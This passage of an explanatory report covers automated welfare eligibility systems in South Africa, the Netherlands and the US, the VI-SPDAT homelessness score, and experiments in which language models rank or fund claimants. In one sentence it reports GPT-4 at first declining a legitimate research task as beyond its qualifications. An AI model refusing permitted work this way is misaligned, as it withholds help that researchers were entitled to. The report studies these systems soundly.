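Applicants could appeal within 90 days, but the regulations barred them from submitting any evidence they had not given in the original application, and the online form had no place to upload any. A person refused because of the R700 therefore could not show what it was for. At the appeal hearing in 2026, campaigners said that 99% of such appeals failed (Roberts 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). This failure rate is weak evidence that the original decisions were sound, because the tribunal looked at the same records that had produced the refusals.

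A 2021 report by SALDRU, a South African research unit, and a team from the National Treasury provides better evidence on errors, and the judgment cites it. The unemployment data were one to two years old, and people move in and out of work quickly. The report estimated that the checks wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, an exclusion error of about 35%. Because it dates from before the bank check took priority, this estimate mainly reflects errors from the databases. The campaigners' figure for the databases in 2026 was similar, at 33%.

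The 2022 regulations also reduced demand. Between March and April 2022, applications fell from over 15.8 million to about 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The lower income limit and the online-only rule took effect together, so their effects cannot be separated.

The Treasury defended the system, arguing that a grant on this scale attracts fraud, that no other method proved income as reliably, and that without the bank check the grant would in effect become universal. It estimated that ignoring loans and gifts would raise the grant's cost by up to R60 billion a year, while the government was already spending about R321.6 billion more than its revenue. It was willing to let people submit new evidence on appeal.

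Twala agreed that a public benefit needs safeguards, and he upheld the form's questions about gifts and other money received. But he struck down both automated checks. He ruled that "income" means money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money that the person has a legal right to. He ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices, allowed new evidence on appeal and told the government to plan increases to both the grant and the income limit. He also concluded that the government kept using the checks to reduce the number of recipients.

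The budget figures make that conclusion plausible. The government accepted that about 18.3 million people had incomes below the threshold. Paying each of them R370 a month would have cost about R81 billion a year, but the 2024/25 budget was R33.6 billion, enough for about 7.6 million people. Even if the checks had made no mistakes, about 59% of the people who met the government's definition of need would have received nothing. Better data could have changed which people the agency left out, but only more money or a stricter rule could have closed the gap. The government would have had to defend a stricter rule in public, whereas the checks had much the same effect without that argument, much as quality control had in American welfare offices.

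The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the judges asked whether the online system unfairly shut out people without phones, internet access or digital skills, and the state warned that carrying out the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year. All South Africa's social grants together cost about R250 billion a year. The court had not given judgment by 25 November, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant, according to Damons (2026), *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and, until the court rules, is holding back the basic income policy that is supposed to replace it.

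### Risk scores in the Netherlands

Dutch agencies used risk scores to choose whom to investigate, but their officials had been conducting intrusive investigations long before they had scores. In 1984 a welfare office cut off Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, after a neighbour who worked there secretly logged visits from a male friend. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations, recounts that she fought the decision in court and won, as Sylvester Smith had in Alabama.

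The Dutch national government later used an algorithm to build risk profiles for childcare benefit, and a scandal broke in 2019. Over six years officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations pushed some families into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021.

Two separate decisions caused the harm. The risk model counted foreign nationality as a warning sign when selecting files for officials to open. Officials also read the law as requiring a family to repay the whole allowance if part of its claim was defective. A mother who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid a €300 share of the fees herself would therefore owe €10,000. Under a proportionate rule, the same biased model would still have wrongly singled out migrants, but a mistake over €300 would have cost a few hundred euros.

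Other Dutch scores used traits that a Victorian charity visitor might have noted. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* found that Rotterdam's algorithm ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. Rotterdam suspended the algorithm. Amsterdam and Leiden also dropped a scorecard that had included education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender.

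Amsterdam then set out to build a fair model, called Smart Check. More than half of the city's investigations into new applications found nothing wrong, and an investigation could delay payment. The city hoped Smart Check would flag fewer people and find more of the applications with major errors. Officials expected the model to save €2.4 million and spare up to 125 people from debt collection each year.

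Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, including whether the applicant had claimed before, her total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out proxies for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose scoring people can inspect, and trained it on records of 3,400 past investigations, which could pass on the investigators' bias.

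The designers also had to define fairness. They wanted applicants of different backgrounds to be wrongly investigated at similar rates, but other reasonable definitions conflict with this one. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 10% of applications in the first group and 20% in the second contain a major error. If a model flags 60% of the faulty applications and 10% of the sound ones in both groups, the rate of wrongful investigation is equal.

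| | Faulty and flagged | Sound but flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Second group | 120 | 80 | 60% |

A flag is then much less reliable for the first group, so an investigator who treats all flags alike will needlessly investigate a larger share of that group's flagged members. Making the flags equally reliable would generally make the rates unequal.

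The first version of the model failed the city's own test in May 2022. Although it had no data on nationality, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality, and it was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged more Dutch nationals and women. To correct the model, the team gave less weight in the training data to non-Western applicants whose forms had contained errors, and more to Western ones. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were then equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

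Welfare recipients on the city's Participation Council, an advisory body, had wanted the project stopped regardless. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everybody was disproportionate. The arithmetic supports them on fraud. If 30 of 1,000 applicants commit fraud and a good model catches 24 of them while wrongly flagging a tenth of the honest ones, it flags 121 people, of whom 97 are honest. But Smart Check looked for major errors of any kind, which are more common than fraud, so the city could expect a smaller share of its flags to be wrong.

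Amsterdam piloted the system on live applications from April to July 2023, and an enforcement officer checked each result, according to the city. Some biases remained, including one against women, though the first version had been biased against men. Amsterdam scrapped the system, the Pulitzer Center reports. The decision was probably right by the city's own standard, but it presumably left the choice of whom to investigate to caseworkers who had also shown a bias against women.

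According to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, Britain's benefits department had deployed only one machine-learning model at scale, which vetted advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The minister said the model was about three times as effective as a control group at finding high-risk requests.

### The digital poorhouse

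The American political scientist Virginia Eubanks gave the best-known account of what these systems have in common. In *From Poorhouse to Database*, a chapter from her 2018 book, she argues that automated decision-making, data mining and predictive analytics have "a remarkable kinship with the poorhouses of the past" and come from punitive and moralistic views of poverty. The "digital poorhouse", she writes, deters poor people from seeking help, polices their work, spending, sexuality and parenting, tries to predict their behaviour, and punishes those who do not comply. She argues that it thereby draws ever finer distinctions between the deserving and the undeserving.

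Her history begins with men who thought much as the English commissioners of 1834 did. In 1821 Josiah Quincy, reporting to the state of Massachusetts, divided paupers into those wholly unable to work and those who were shirking, and proposed to refuse public help to anyone who would not enter an institution. Both the workhouse test and the automated systems let an agency decide many cases with few staff by treating something the claimant fails to do as evidence against the claim. Refusing the workhouse counted as proof of other means, a missing utility bill in Indiana counted as a refusal to cooperate, and an unanswered question in Michigan could count as fraud.

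One objection is that many of these failures came from ordinary bad rules or bad data. Robodebt rested on a mistake about averages that implies no view of the poor. South Africa's databases were out of date. Boston's welfare office refused eligible families over paperwork using clerks and paper files, so computers are not the cause. Not all officials wanted to punish claimants, either. Amsterdam built Smart Check partly to spare people needless investigations, published how it worked, and dropped it when it failed. If this objection is right, agencies mainly need more current records and competent testing, and the comparison with poorhouses is a distraction.

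Bad data can explain how these systems started, but it does not explain well why they lasted, because officials should correct simple mistakes fairly soon after learning of them. Michigan took almost two years to put staff back in charge of fraud findings. Australia kept using its method for three years after criticism became loud and five years after a government department had advice that the method was unlawful. South Africa's government was still defending its database checks in court in 2024, although both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable.

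Another possible explanation, besides contempt for the poor, is that these systems brought in or saved money, and the people they wrongly refused were badly placed to object. The financial motive is also old. The keeper of the poorhouse in Troy, New York, facing an inquiry into sexual abuse there in 1905, answered that his management had saved the county five to six thousand dollars a year.

Eubanks's stronger claim, that the systems sort people by moral worth, fits some cases much better than others. It fits Rotterdam, where clothing and language fluency counted, and the childcare scandal, where nationality counted. Both were tests of identity in CARIN terms. The claim does not fit Robodebt, which would have sent the same bill to anyone with uneven earnings. However, a government might have hesitated longer before sending such bills to people it thought more deserving.

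Accurate data would have prevented some of the harm. With true fortnightly earnings, Robodebt would have raised few false debts, and up-to-date databases would have helped many of the 4.5 million South Africans. But the South African banks reported deposits correctly, and the harm came from the rule that treated every deposit as income. Indiana's record that a bill had not arrived was often true, and the Dutch parent in the example could not prove the €300. In these cases officials had chosen the harshest interpretation of a deposit, a missing bill or an unproved payment.

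## Vulnerability scores and language models that rank claimants, 2013 to 2026

Robodebt and the South African database checks divided claimants into people the state would pay and people it would not. Homelessness services in the United States have to rank people, because far more qualify for housing than the services can house. At the start of 2024, Los Angeles had more than 75,000 homeless people and about 22,000 units of permanent housing for them, most of which already had tenants, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025).

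Many places used to give out housing by order of arrival, by luck, or as a reward for good behaviour. The federal housing department now requires the local services it funds to use a standard assessment and give priority to the most vulnerable applicants. The questionnaire they chose most often was the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), which the consulting firm OrgCode and the organisation Community Solutions released in 2013.

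### A score out of 17

The 2015 version for single adults, printed in OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index* (2015), takes about seven minutes. A staff member or volunteer reads out 27 questions, most of them yes-or-no. The interviewer needs no training and does not check the answers, and the person being interviewed can decline any question.

| Part of the form | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
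| Age | 1 | Being 60 or over |
| Housing history | 2 | Sleeping outside the shelter system; a year without a home, or four spells of homelessness in three years |
| Risks | 4 | Four or more recent contacts with hospitals, crisis services, police or jail; violence or self-harm; legal trouble; being exploited or taking risks such as selling sex |
| Daily life | 4 | Debts or no income; no fulfilling activity; trouble washing or eating; a relationship breakdown that led to homelessness |
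| Health | 6 | Physical illness; drink or drugs; mental illness; all three together; not taking medicine as prescribed; homelessness caused by abuse or trauma |

A score of 0 to 3 leads to a recommendation of "no housing intervention". A score of 4 to 7 leads to a fuller assessment for rapid re-housing, which is short-term help with rent. A score of 8 or more leads to an assessment for permanent supportive housing, which comes with long-term support.

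A hypothetical 50-year-old man sleeps in a doorway and has been homeless for two years. He has heart disease, and depression makes it hard for him to live alone. His drinking has cost him a flat, he owes his old landlord money, and nothing in his day makes him happy. He gets seven points for these things and an eighth for combining physical illness, mental illness and drinking, which qualifies him for supportive housing on the form. If he chooses not to tell a volunteer about his drinking, he loses two points, and a score of six qualifies him for a few months' rent instead.

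The form also gives very different problems the same score. A pregnant woman with kidney disease gets one point for physical health, and so does a healthy man who says he avoids doctors when he is ill.

The VI-SPDAT reverses the older conduct tests. In 1953, drug addiction and irregular work counted against applicants to the New York City Housing Authority, whereas sharing needles, selling sex and spending nights in jail can all raise a VI-SPDAT score because they count as dangers to the person. Staff had to change their advice. One assessor in Minnesota recalled that they used to tell people not to have any problems if they wanted a place on a programme, and now had to ask for complete honesty. People who still hid their problems would get lower scores.

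The VI-SPDAT spread quickly because it was free, needed no training and arrived when services needed a way to meet the federal rule. By 2015 more than a thousand communities in the United States, Canada and Australia were using OrgCode's family of tools, of which the VI-SPDAT was the shortest. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) uses data on 63,764 people assessed in Los Angeles between 2015 and 2019.

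### What the score measured

The tool spread before researchers had tested it much, and their later results were mixed. The National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022) describes one study in which scores on the youth version predicted who would become homeless again, and another in which scores for single adults did not. People's answers could also depend on who asked the questions. Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues (2019) report in *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* that scores correlated only very weakly with established measures of mental illness and addiction.

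Wilkey and colleagues also looked for racial differences, using records from the Portland, Seattle and Roanoke areas. About 35% of white single adults scored 8 or more, against 31% of Black, Indigenous and other people of colour. In a regression model, the odds of a high score for people of colour were 0.76 times the odds for white people. If 35% of white people score high, that ratio implies about 29% of people of colour do. They describe this as "32% less likely", which overstates the gap. Among families, race made no clear difference to the recommendation.

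A gap in scores does not prove that a questionnaire is biased, because one group may be in more danger. Differences on individual questions are more informative. White single adults were more likely to gain eight of the 16 points that Wilkey and colleagues examined, and people of colour were more likely to gain three, including the one for sleeping outside the shelter system. Some of the eight depend on more than a person's condition. The medicine point goes to people who are not taking something a doctor prescribed, so a person who has never had a doctor can't earn it. Another point goes to people who say that relatives or a partner caused their homelessness. Wilkey and colleagues suggest that some Black respondents are less likely to blame people close to them, which would make them less likely to get that point.

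Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the VI-SPDAT with a machine-learning score in August 2020. The county's 2018 analysis had found that VI-SPDAT scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. Former clients said the interview took 45 minutes and covered painful subjects. The new system replaces the interview with three models that use county records, including health care, child welfare and jail records. They predict whether, in the next 12 months, a person will go to jail, be hospitalized for a mental health or addiction crisis, or visit an emergency room at least four times. The county combines the predictions into a score from 1 to 10.

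Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, compared the periods before and after the change. The VI-SPDAT had tended to give white people higher scores, while the new scores had a similar spread among Black and white people. Services also followed the new score more closely than they would have before. But the racial gap in who got a place on a housing programme did not shrink, as services took on more Black people and more white people than before.

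Part of the explanation is a second questionnaire that the county kept for people with too few records to score. White people were about twice as likely to take it, largely because the county had fewer records on them. The county used whichever score was higher, so the questionnaire could move a person up the list but never down. White people who took it were also much more likely to get a place, partly because more of them met other conditions, such as being a veteran or chronically homeless. Correcting a score may therefore change little if the other allocation rules stay the same.

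Allegheny's models also redefine vulnerability as the risk of a few expensive events that county computers record. A man who gets steadily sicker in a tent without calling an ambulance does not score as very vulnerable.

### Why its makers gave it up

Some places had already dropped the VI-SPDAT. Hennepin County (2020), which includes Minneapolis, announced that its committees had voted in March to stop using it, citing the findings of Wilkey and colleagues and the distress the questions caused.

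In December 2020, OrgCode's *The Time Seems Right* proposed replacing the tool over a year or two. The firm did not want to withdraw it at once, because so many places had built it into their databases that the system might "come to a grinding halt". A month later OrgCode said it would put no more time or money into the tool, explaining that communities used the form however they liked, few had adopted an improved version released in spring 2020, and arguments about it were distracting people from housing anyone.

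OrgCode accepted that it had never designed the VI-SPDAT with racial or gender equity in mind. It added that it had not used race or gender as criteria because lawyers had advised that doing so would break fair housing law. But it thought many critics had blamed the form for other people's misuse. It said the form was meant for triage, a quick sorting of people before a proper assessment, but communities had treated the score as the decision.

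The defence is partly fair. The form says that it "does not make decisions; it informs decisions", and an agency with enough caseworkers could have followed that advice. But the same form lists "no housing intervention" beside a score of 3, and the *VI-SPDAT Manual* tells services that the tool will help match people with suitable support. OrgCode made the form for communities too busy to assess everyone fully, and these were the least able to do the second assessment.

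Los Angeles now uses the score to decide who is eligible for supportive housing rather than to order the queue. *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (USC Center for AI in Society, 2023) describes the three-year project to reduce racial bias that produced the city's revised version. A city committee found that Black clients got supportive housing at least as often as others but returned to homelessness much more often. Johnston and colleagues cite work showing that a policy can rarely equalise both the rate at which groups get housing and the rate at which they return to homelessness, so even with better questions, somebody has to choose between equal access and equal results.

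Johnston and colleagues also interviewed 13 people who shape housing policy in Los Angeles and showed them an algorithm for matching people with housing. The interviewees welcomed the idea, provided humans kept making decisions alongside it. The algorithm was a statistical model built for that task. A general-purpose language model is much easier to obtain, and a caseworker can paste in claimants' answers and ask who should come first.

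### Whom to help, the worst off or the likeliest to succeed

Kube, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Just resource allocation?*, drew ten pairs of households from homelessness records in St. Louis. They asked 458 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose one household in each pair for transitional housing, a longer stay with support. The other would get a bed in an emergency shelter. Some participants saw only facts such as income, disability and number of children. Others also saw a computer model's estimate of each household's risk (low, medium or high) of becoming homeless again within two years.

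Some participants gave the better place to the household at higher risk, and others gave it to the household at lower risk. For example, one family might have an 80% chance of becoming homeless again after a night shelter and 75% after transitional housing, while another has 40% and 10%. The first family is in much greater danger, but the second would gain more from transitional housing. Federal policy on homelessness favours the first family. Seeing the risk estimates made participants follow their own inclination more consistently, and moved some undecided participants towards the household at lower risk.

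Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, put the same ten pairs to eight language models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each question ten times. GPT-4 at first declined the task as beyond its qualifications, but answered when they asked again.

When the models saw only the facts about each household, they tended to repeat their choice for a given pair but followed no clear principle across pairs. They might favour the household at higher risk in one pair and the household at lower risk in another. When they saw only the risk estimates, all eight models became highly consistent. All but GPT-3.5, the oldest, then gave the better place to the household at lower risk, which is the opposite of what federal policy requires.

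### Ranking the same households twice

Pokharel and colleagues then used real assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, collected in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. For each person or family, they had the answers to a VI-SPDAT questionnaire, the resulting score, and a score from a local tool that measures medical frailty. They also knew who later received intensive help.

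Language models do badly when asked to put hundreds of cases in order at once, so the researchers built each ranking from pairs. They picked about 40% of all possible pairs at random, or roughly 21,000 for the single adults. For each pair, the prompt described the two kinds of help and asked the model which household should get transitional housing. Rank Centrality then turned the choices into a list. It works like a counter that moves repeatedly from a household to one that beat it, and it ranks households by how much time the counter spends on each. Beating a strong household therefore counts for more than beating a weak one.

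The researchers did this twice with each of two models and compared the two lists. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order both times.

| Group | Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | DeepSeek (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Suppose St. Louis had places for the 70 families at the top of Llama's first list. With a correlation of 0.13 between the two lists, and assuming the scores follow bell curves, only about ten of those families would also be in the top 70 on the second list, compared with seven if the second list were random.

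The researchers also estimated which answers had most influenced each list, and these changed between runs. Living in a car slightly affected the ranking of single adults in Llama's first list, but the direction of the effect reversed in its second. Refusals to answer a question were often among the strongest influences.

The models' rankings barely correlated with the official scores, with coefficients from −0.20 to 0.22 for the VI-SPDAT and from −0.03 to 0.16 for the frailty score. This is weaker evidence against the models than their own inconsistency, because the VI-SPDAT is a doubtful standard. The prompt also asked which household to "prioritize" without telling the models to put the most vulnerable first, so a model could have followed it by favouring families likely to do well and still disagreed with a vulnerability score.

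The rankings can also be compared with caseworkers' decisions. Among single adults, Llama ranked a person who received intensive help above one who did not about 62% of the time, and the VI-SPDAT did so about 69% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. For families and young people, neither the models nor the official scores did much better than guessing, with results between 51% and 57%. Caseworkers may have used knowledge that no form contained, but they also had to wait for a suitable flat to become free, so their decisions did not depend only on whom they thought most in need.

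Both ranking models were small even for their time, and newer ones have long been better. The researchers used them because the records were confidential and had to stay on the researchers' own computers. A local agency with the same duty of confidentiality might also want to use a small model that runs in its own office. But the correlations in the table are little guide to what a leading model would do now.

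### Newer experiments with money and goods

Later experiments have used stronger models, but none has ranked the same real claimants twice, as the St. Louis test did. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide several objects fairly among a group of people, given how much each person valued each object.

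Suppose Ann values each of ten objects at 6 and Ben values each at 4. Giving Ann everything produces a total value of 60, and giving them five each produces 50. When asked to be fair, the models leaned towards the higher total. They achieved 92% to 94% of the greatest possible value, but typically left someone with a strong reason for envy. In the average GPT-4o division, the most envious person valued their own share at only about 35% of someone else's, even after one object was removed from the other share. A standard algorithm eliminated envy by this measure and still achieved 86% of the greatest possible value.

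The wording of the instruction mattered more than the setting. It made little difference whether the prompt described heirlooms for siblings or machines for teams. GPT-4o and Gemini came much closer to an envy-free division when the researchers stated the condition as a mathematical problem and left out the word "fair". Claude still favoured the higher total.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models divide tasks among recipients who differed in how productively they would use them. Most models put total output ahead of equality, and models with better general reputations did not necessarily allocate better. Common persuasion techniques easily changed the allocations. That would be a serious weakness in a benefit office, where every applicant has a reason to be persuasive and some are much better at it than others.

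### Dividing $10,000 by blame

None of these experiments examined why people were in need. Lukk built the benchmark FairFund-Bench around that question, writing 75 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real GoFundMe campaigns. Each appeal appeared under names suggesting a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, for a total of 600 requests.

The appeals came in sets of five that differed only in their account of the cause. In all five appeals of one set, the writer has lost the use of a car, cannot get to work, is two months behind with the rent and faces eviction. The first gives no cause. In the second, an accident wrecked the car. In the third, the writer kept putting off repairs until the engine failed. In the fourth, the writer crashed and was charged with drunk driving. The fifth is the same as the fourth, except that the writer takes responsibility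 and has started counselling.

Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated appeals one at a time, ranked them in groups, and divided $10,000 among the members of a group. An equal split among five members would give each $2,000. The results below are averages across the models.

| Comparison | Extra money for the first |
|---|---|
| Outside cause over self-caused need | $469 |
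| Self-caused need over a stigmatised cause, such as drinking | $691 |
| Stigmatised cause with a stated effort to change over the same cause without one | $795 |

The last figure is pulled up considerably by Grok 4.20, which gave $3,508 more to people who said they were changing. The average for the other 13 models is roughly $590. When dividing the money, all 14 models favored the same group in each of the three comparisons, and the larger models generally did so more strongly than the smallest ones. If that trend holds, the pattern will not necessarily disappear as models become more capable.

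Race and gender had much smaller effects, which depended on how obvious the comparison was. When four appeals were identical apart from the names, most models gave every person the same amount, and the average gap between white claimants and each of the other groups was $36. When the appeals also told different stories, which made the test harder to spot, that gap rose to $121, and the gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102. The direction of the bias could also change with the task. The models slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but put Asian claimants slightly behind white ones when ranking appeals side by side.

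Lukk suggests that the models may split the money equally because they recognise a test of bias, because they learned from similar tests in their training data, or simply because it is right to give equal amounts to people in equal circumstances. But when appeals differed only in cause, and so in how much the claimant was to blame, the typical model split the money equally in only 3% of groups, although these were just as easy to recognise as a test.

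Nobody has shown the same appeals to people and asked them to divide the money, so the benchmark has no human baseline. Surveys based on the CARIN criteria predict the direction of the gaps but not their size. A person dividing the same $10,000 might take $200 or $2,000 from the drunk driver, so it is unknown whether the models are harsher or more lenient than the public.

### Steady about blame, unsteady about need

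Together, the St. Louis and FairFund-Bench results seem to show that language models make firm judgments about blame and hardly any about need, but this contrast is partly due to the design of the experiments. FairFund-Bench used much stronger models, which never had to weigh one kind of need against another because each group contained only medical, only rent or only education appeals. Its findings are also averages over many comparisons, whereas the St. Louis test measured whether individual households kept their places.

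The average gap between a model's awards to blameless and blamed claimants can be steady even when its individual decisions vary widely. For example, a model might give the blameless claimant $470 more on average, while other details of the claimants' stories typically move that gap by $1,500 in either direction. The average over 120 comparisons would then nearly always fall between about $200 and $740, but the blamed claimant would get more money in almost four comparisons out of ten.

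Comparing the households is also harder. In the car example, a single sentence indicates blame, and almost everything a model has read about drunk driving supports that judgment. The St. Louis questionnaires had between 25 and 54 questions. To compare two households, a model might have to weigh a chronic illness against three small children, or a month living in a car against a year sleeping on relatives' sofas, with several answers missing. People disagree about such trade-offs, and the prompt did not say how to make them. A small preference in either direction, or even the order of the two households in the prompt, could then decide the result.

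The ten pairs support this explanation, because the same models were erratic when given a table of facts and steady when given a single risk label. The division of objects also supports it, because two of the three models did better with an exact condition than with the word "fair". If the explanation is right, a current model might rank households consistently when an agency tells it precisely what counts and by how much. But those instructions would amount to a points system, and an ordinary program could add up the points more cheaply. The model would be more useful for reading a caseworker's notes and finding the facts that the points depend on.

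### Should a model share the public's view of blame?

Lukk describes the models by comparing them with public opinion, and warns against treating that opinion as a target. There is still a case for doing so. Taxpayers and donors may withdraw their support if a model treats a drunk driver and an accident victim alike. The case is strongest for a charity whose donors expect it to choose as they would. Some philosophers of equality, among them G. A. Cohen, also distinguish disadvantages that people chose from those they did not. And a model must have some pattern of preferences, so copying a widely shared one may seem better than accepting whatever a company's training produces.

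The surveys that show people penalising self-inflicted need also show them ranking migrants last, and hardly anybody building an eligibility system would want to copy that. A developer who copies the first pattern and removes the second has made a moral choice and can no longer justify it by citing public opinion. Blame is also easy to hide in a written appeal. A person who admits to driving drunk gets less than one who mentions only the accident, and anyone can claim to have started counselling. A model that rewards such statements partly measures candour and skill at writing appeals.

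A model's ranking may also conflict with an agency's policy. On the VI-SPDAT, losing a flat through drinking adds a point and can move a person up the queue for housing. In FairFund-Bench, models give hundreds of dollars less to a person with the same kind of history. If a homelessness service used one of these models to rank its clients, the model could penalise drinkers despite the service's own rule, and staff who saw only the final list would have trouble noticing.

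Public support for penalising claimants who are to blame for their need is a reason for legislators to consider a rule about it. A model should apply any such rule in the law, but no harsher one. If the law has none, the model has no authority to penalise these claimants, and the $469 gap is an error.

Asking a model to consider only need may not stop it from treating people differently according to what caused their need. When Lukk repeated part of the experiment with an instruction to favour those "who would benefit most from receiving the funds", the typical model's gap between need with outside causes and self-caused need rose from $165 to $280.

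## AI tools in benefit offices, 2024 to 2026

The language models in the St. Louis and FairFund-Bench experiments chose between claimants, but benefit offices have mostly bought AI for narrower jobs. A model can turn written policy into program code, summarise a claimant's file for a caseworker, flag likely errors, or decide the claim. If the model does not decide the claim, a person does, though the model may influence what that person looks at.

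Researchers have tested how well models turn the benefit rules of several American states into code. When handling case files, offices use AI mainly to read documents, and there is little evidence about AI summaries. Michigan's software extracts figures from scanned payslips so that staff don't have to type them in. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information for unemployment claims, and some states are introducing chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) used Llama 3.1 to analyse caseworkers' notes, but only from one Canadian child welfare agency.

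Journalists have not found a language model that decides claims alone among the tools Michigan, Nevada, West Virginia and Florida have bought for SNAP. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say their staff decide, and Florida has left the question open. Older software, including Michigan's MiDAS, has made decisions without staff. Axios describes an Arkansas algorithm that set disabled people's home care hours and cut them for thousands. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued, found that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked.

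### The 2025 cost-sharing law

States have a new reason to buy software that finds errors. The federal government used to pay the full cost of SNAP benefits and about half the cost of running the programme. From October 2027, a budget law passed in July 2025 requires a state to pay part of the benefits if its payment error rate, which does not count wrongful refusals, is 6% or more. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026) gives the schedule.

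| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 financial year. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* cites an estimate that 35 states could have to pay.

Because the schedule rises in steps, a small change in a state's error rate can greatly change what it owes. A state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year would owe $100 million at an error rate of 6.00% and nothing at 5.99%, a difference of $200,000 in mistakes. The law also delays payment by one or two years for states with rates of 13.33% or more in 2025 or 2026, so a state at 13.4% could pay nothing in the first year while a state at 12% paid 15% of its benefit costs.

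The argument for the law is that states make the errors while federal taxpayers pay for them. In *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Turman (2026) opposes any delay, arguing that it would let states with high error rates keep passing the cost to the federal government.

However, the law also rewards refusals more than the old arrangement did. When the federal government paid the full cost of benefits, a state that refused an entitled family saved only its half of the cost of handling the case. With a 15% share of benefits, the state would also save $540 a year on a family entitled to $300 a month. As under AFDC, a state can lower its error rate by refusing families whose cases are prone to mistakes. Since October 2026, states have had to pay 75% of administrative costs, so hiring caseworkers to reduce errors costs them more.

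On 6 December 2026 negotiators from both parties released a farm bill that would delay the increase in states' share of SNAP costs until the 2030 financial year. *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026) reports that Republicans had offered a one-year delay before the midterm elections. The bill is not yet law, and the conservative House Freedom Caucus opposes the delay, according to Times Republican's *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance* (2026).

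The same article quotes an official of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, who says 5.7 million people have already lost SNAP. Some of them will have lost it correctly under the stricter eligibility rules in the 2025 law. But the center's *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* argues that the fall in participation is too large for those rules to explain, and that many children, older people and disabled people whom the rules did not target are also losing food aid.

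### Error flags in Michigan, Nevada, West Virginia and Florida

The best documented tool is the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), which combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies in SNAP cases before staff approve them. It runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). In March 2026 David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told a Senate subcommittee that MiCARA had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months, more than a team of people could manage in a year.

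He also said it had found more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. Blake compares that sum with all 17,500 reviews, but Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports that the errors came from about 1,500 of them.

What the $150,000 figure shows about MiCARA depends on whether it covers 17,500 cases or 1,500. Suppose the average benefit is $300 a month and payment errors equal about 10% of benefits, roughly Michigan's official rate. Then 17,500 cases would contain about $525,000 of errors a month, and the tool would have found less than a third of that amount. But 1,500 cases would contain only about $45,000 of errors, less than a third of the $150,000. That could mean the tool had picked out the worst cases, or that many of its flags were wrong. The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case that has no error.

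Knezek also told the senators that the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud". Most payment errors are unintentional, and the state had already wrongly treated mismatched records as fraud when it used MiDAS. The department says eligibility staff make every decision. When States Newsroom asked whether applicants are told that AI is reviewing their cases, a spokeswoman answered that they are told about data matching and review in general. The ACLU of Michigan has asked for records that would show whether the tool makes more mistakes on complicated applications or on applications from people whose first language is not English.

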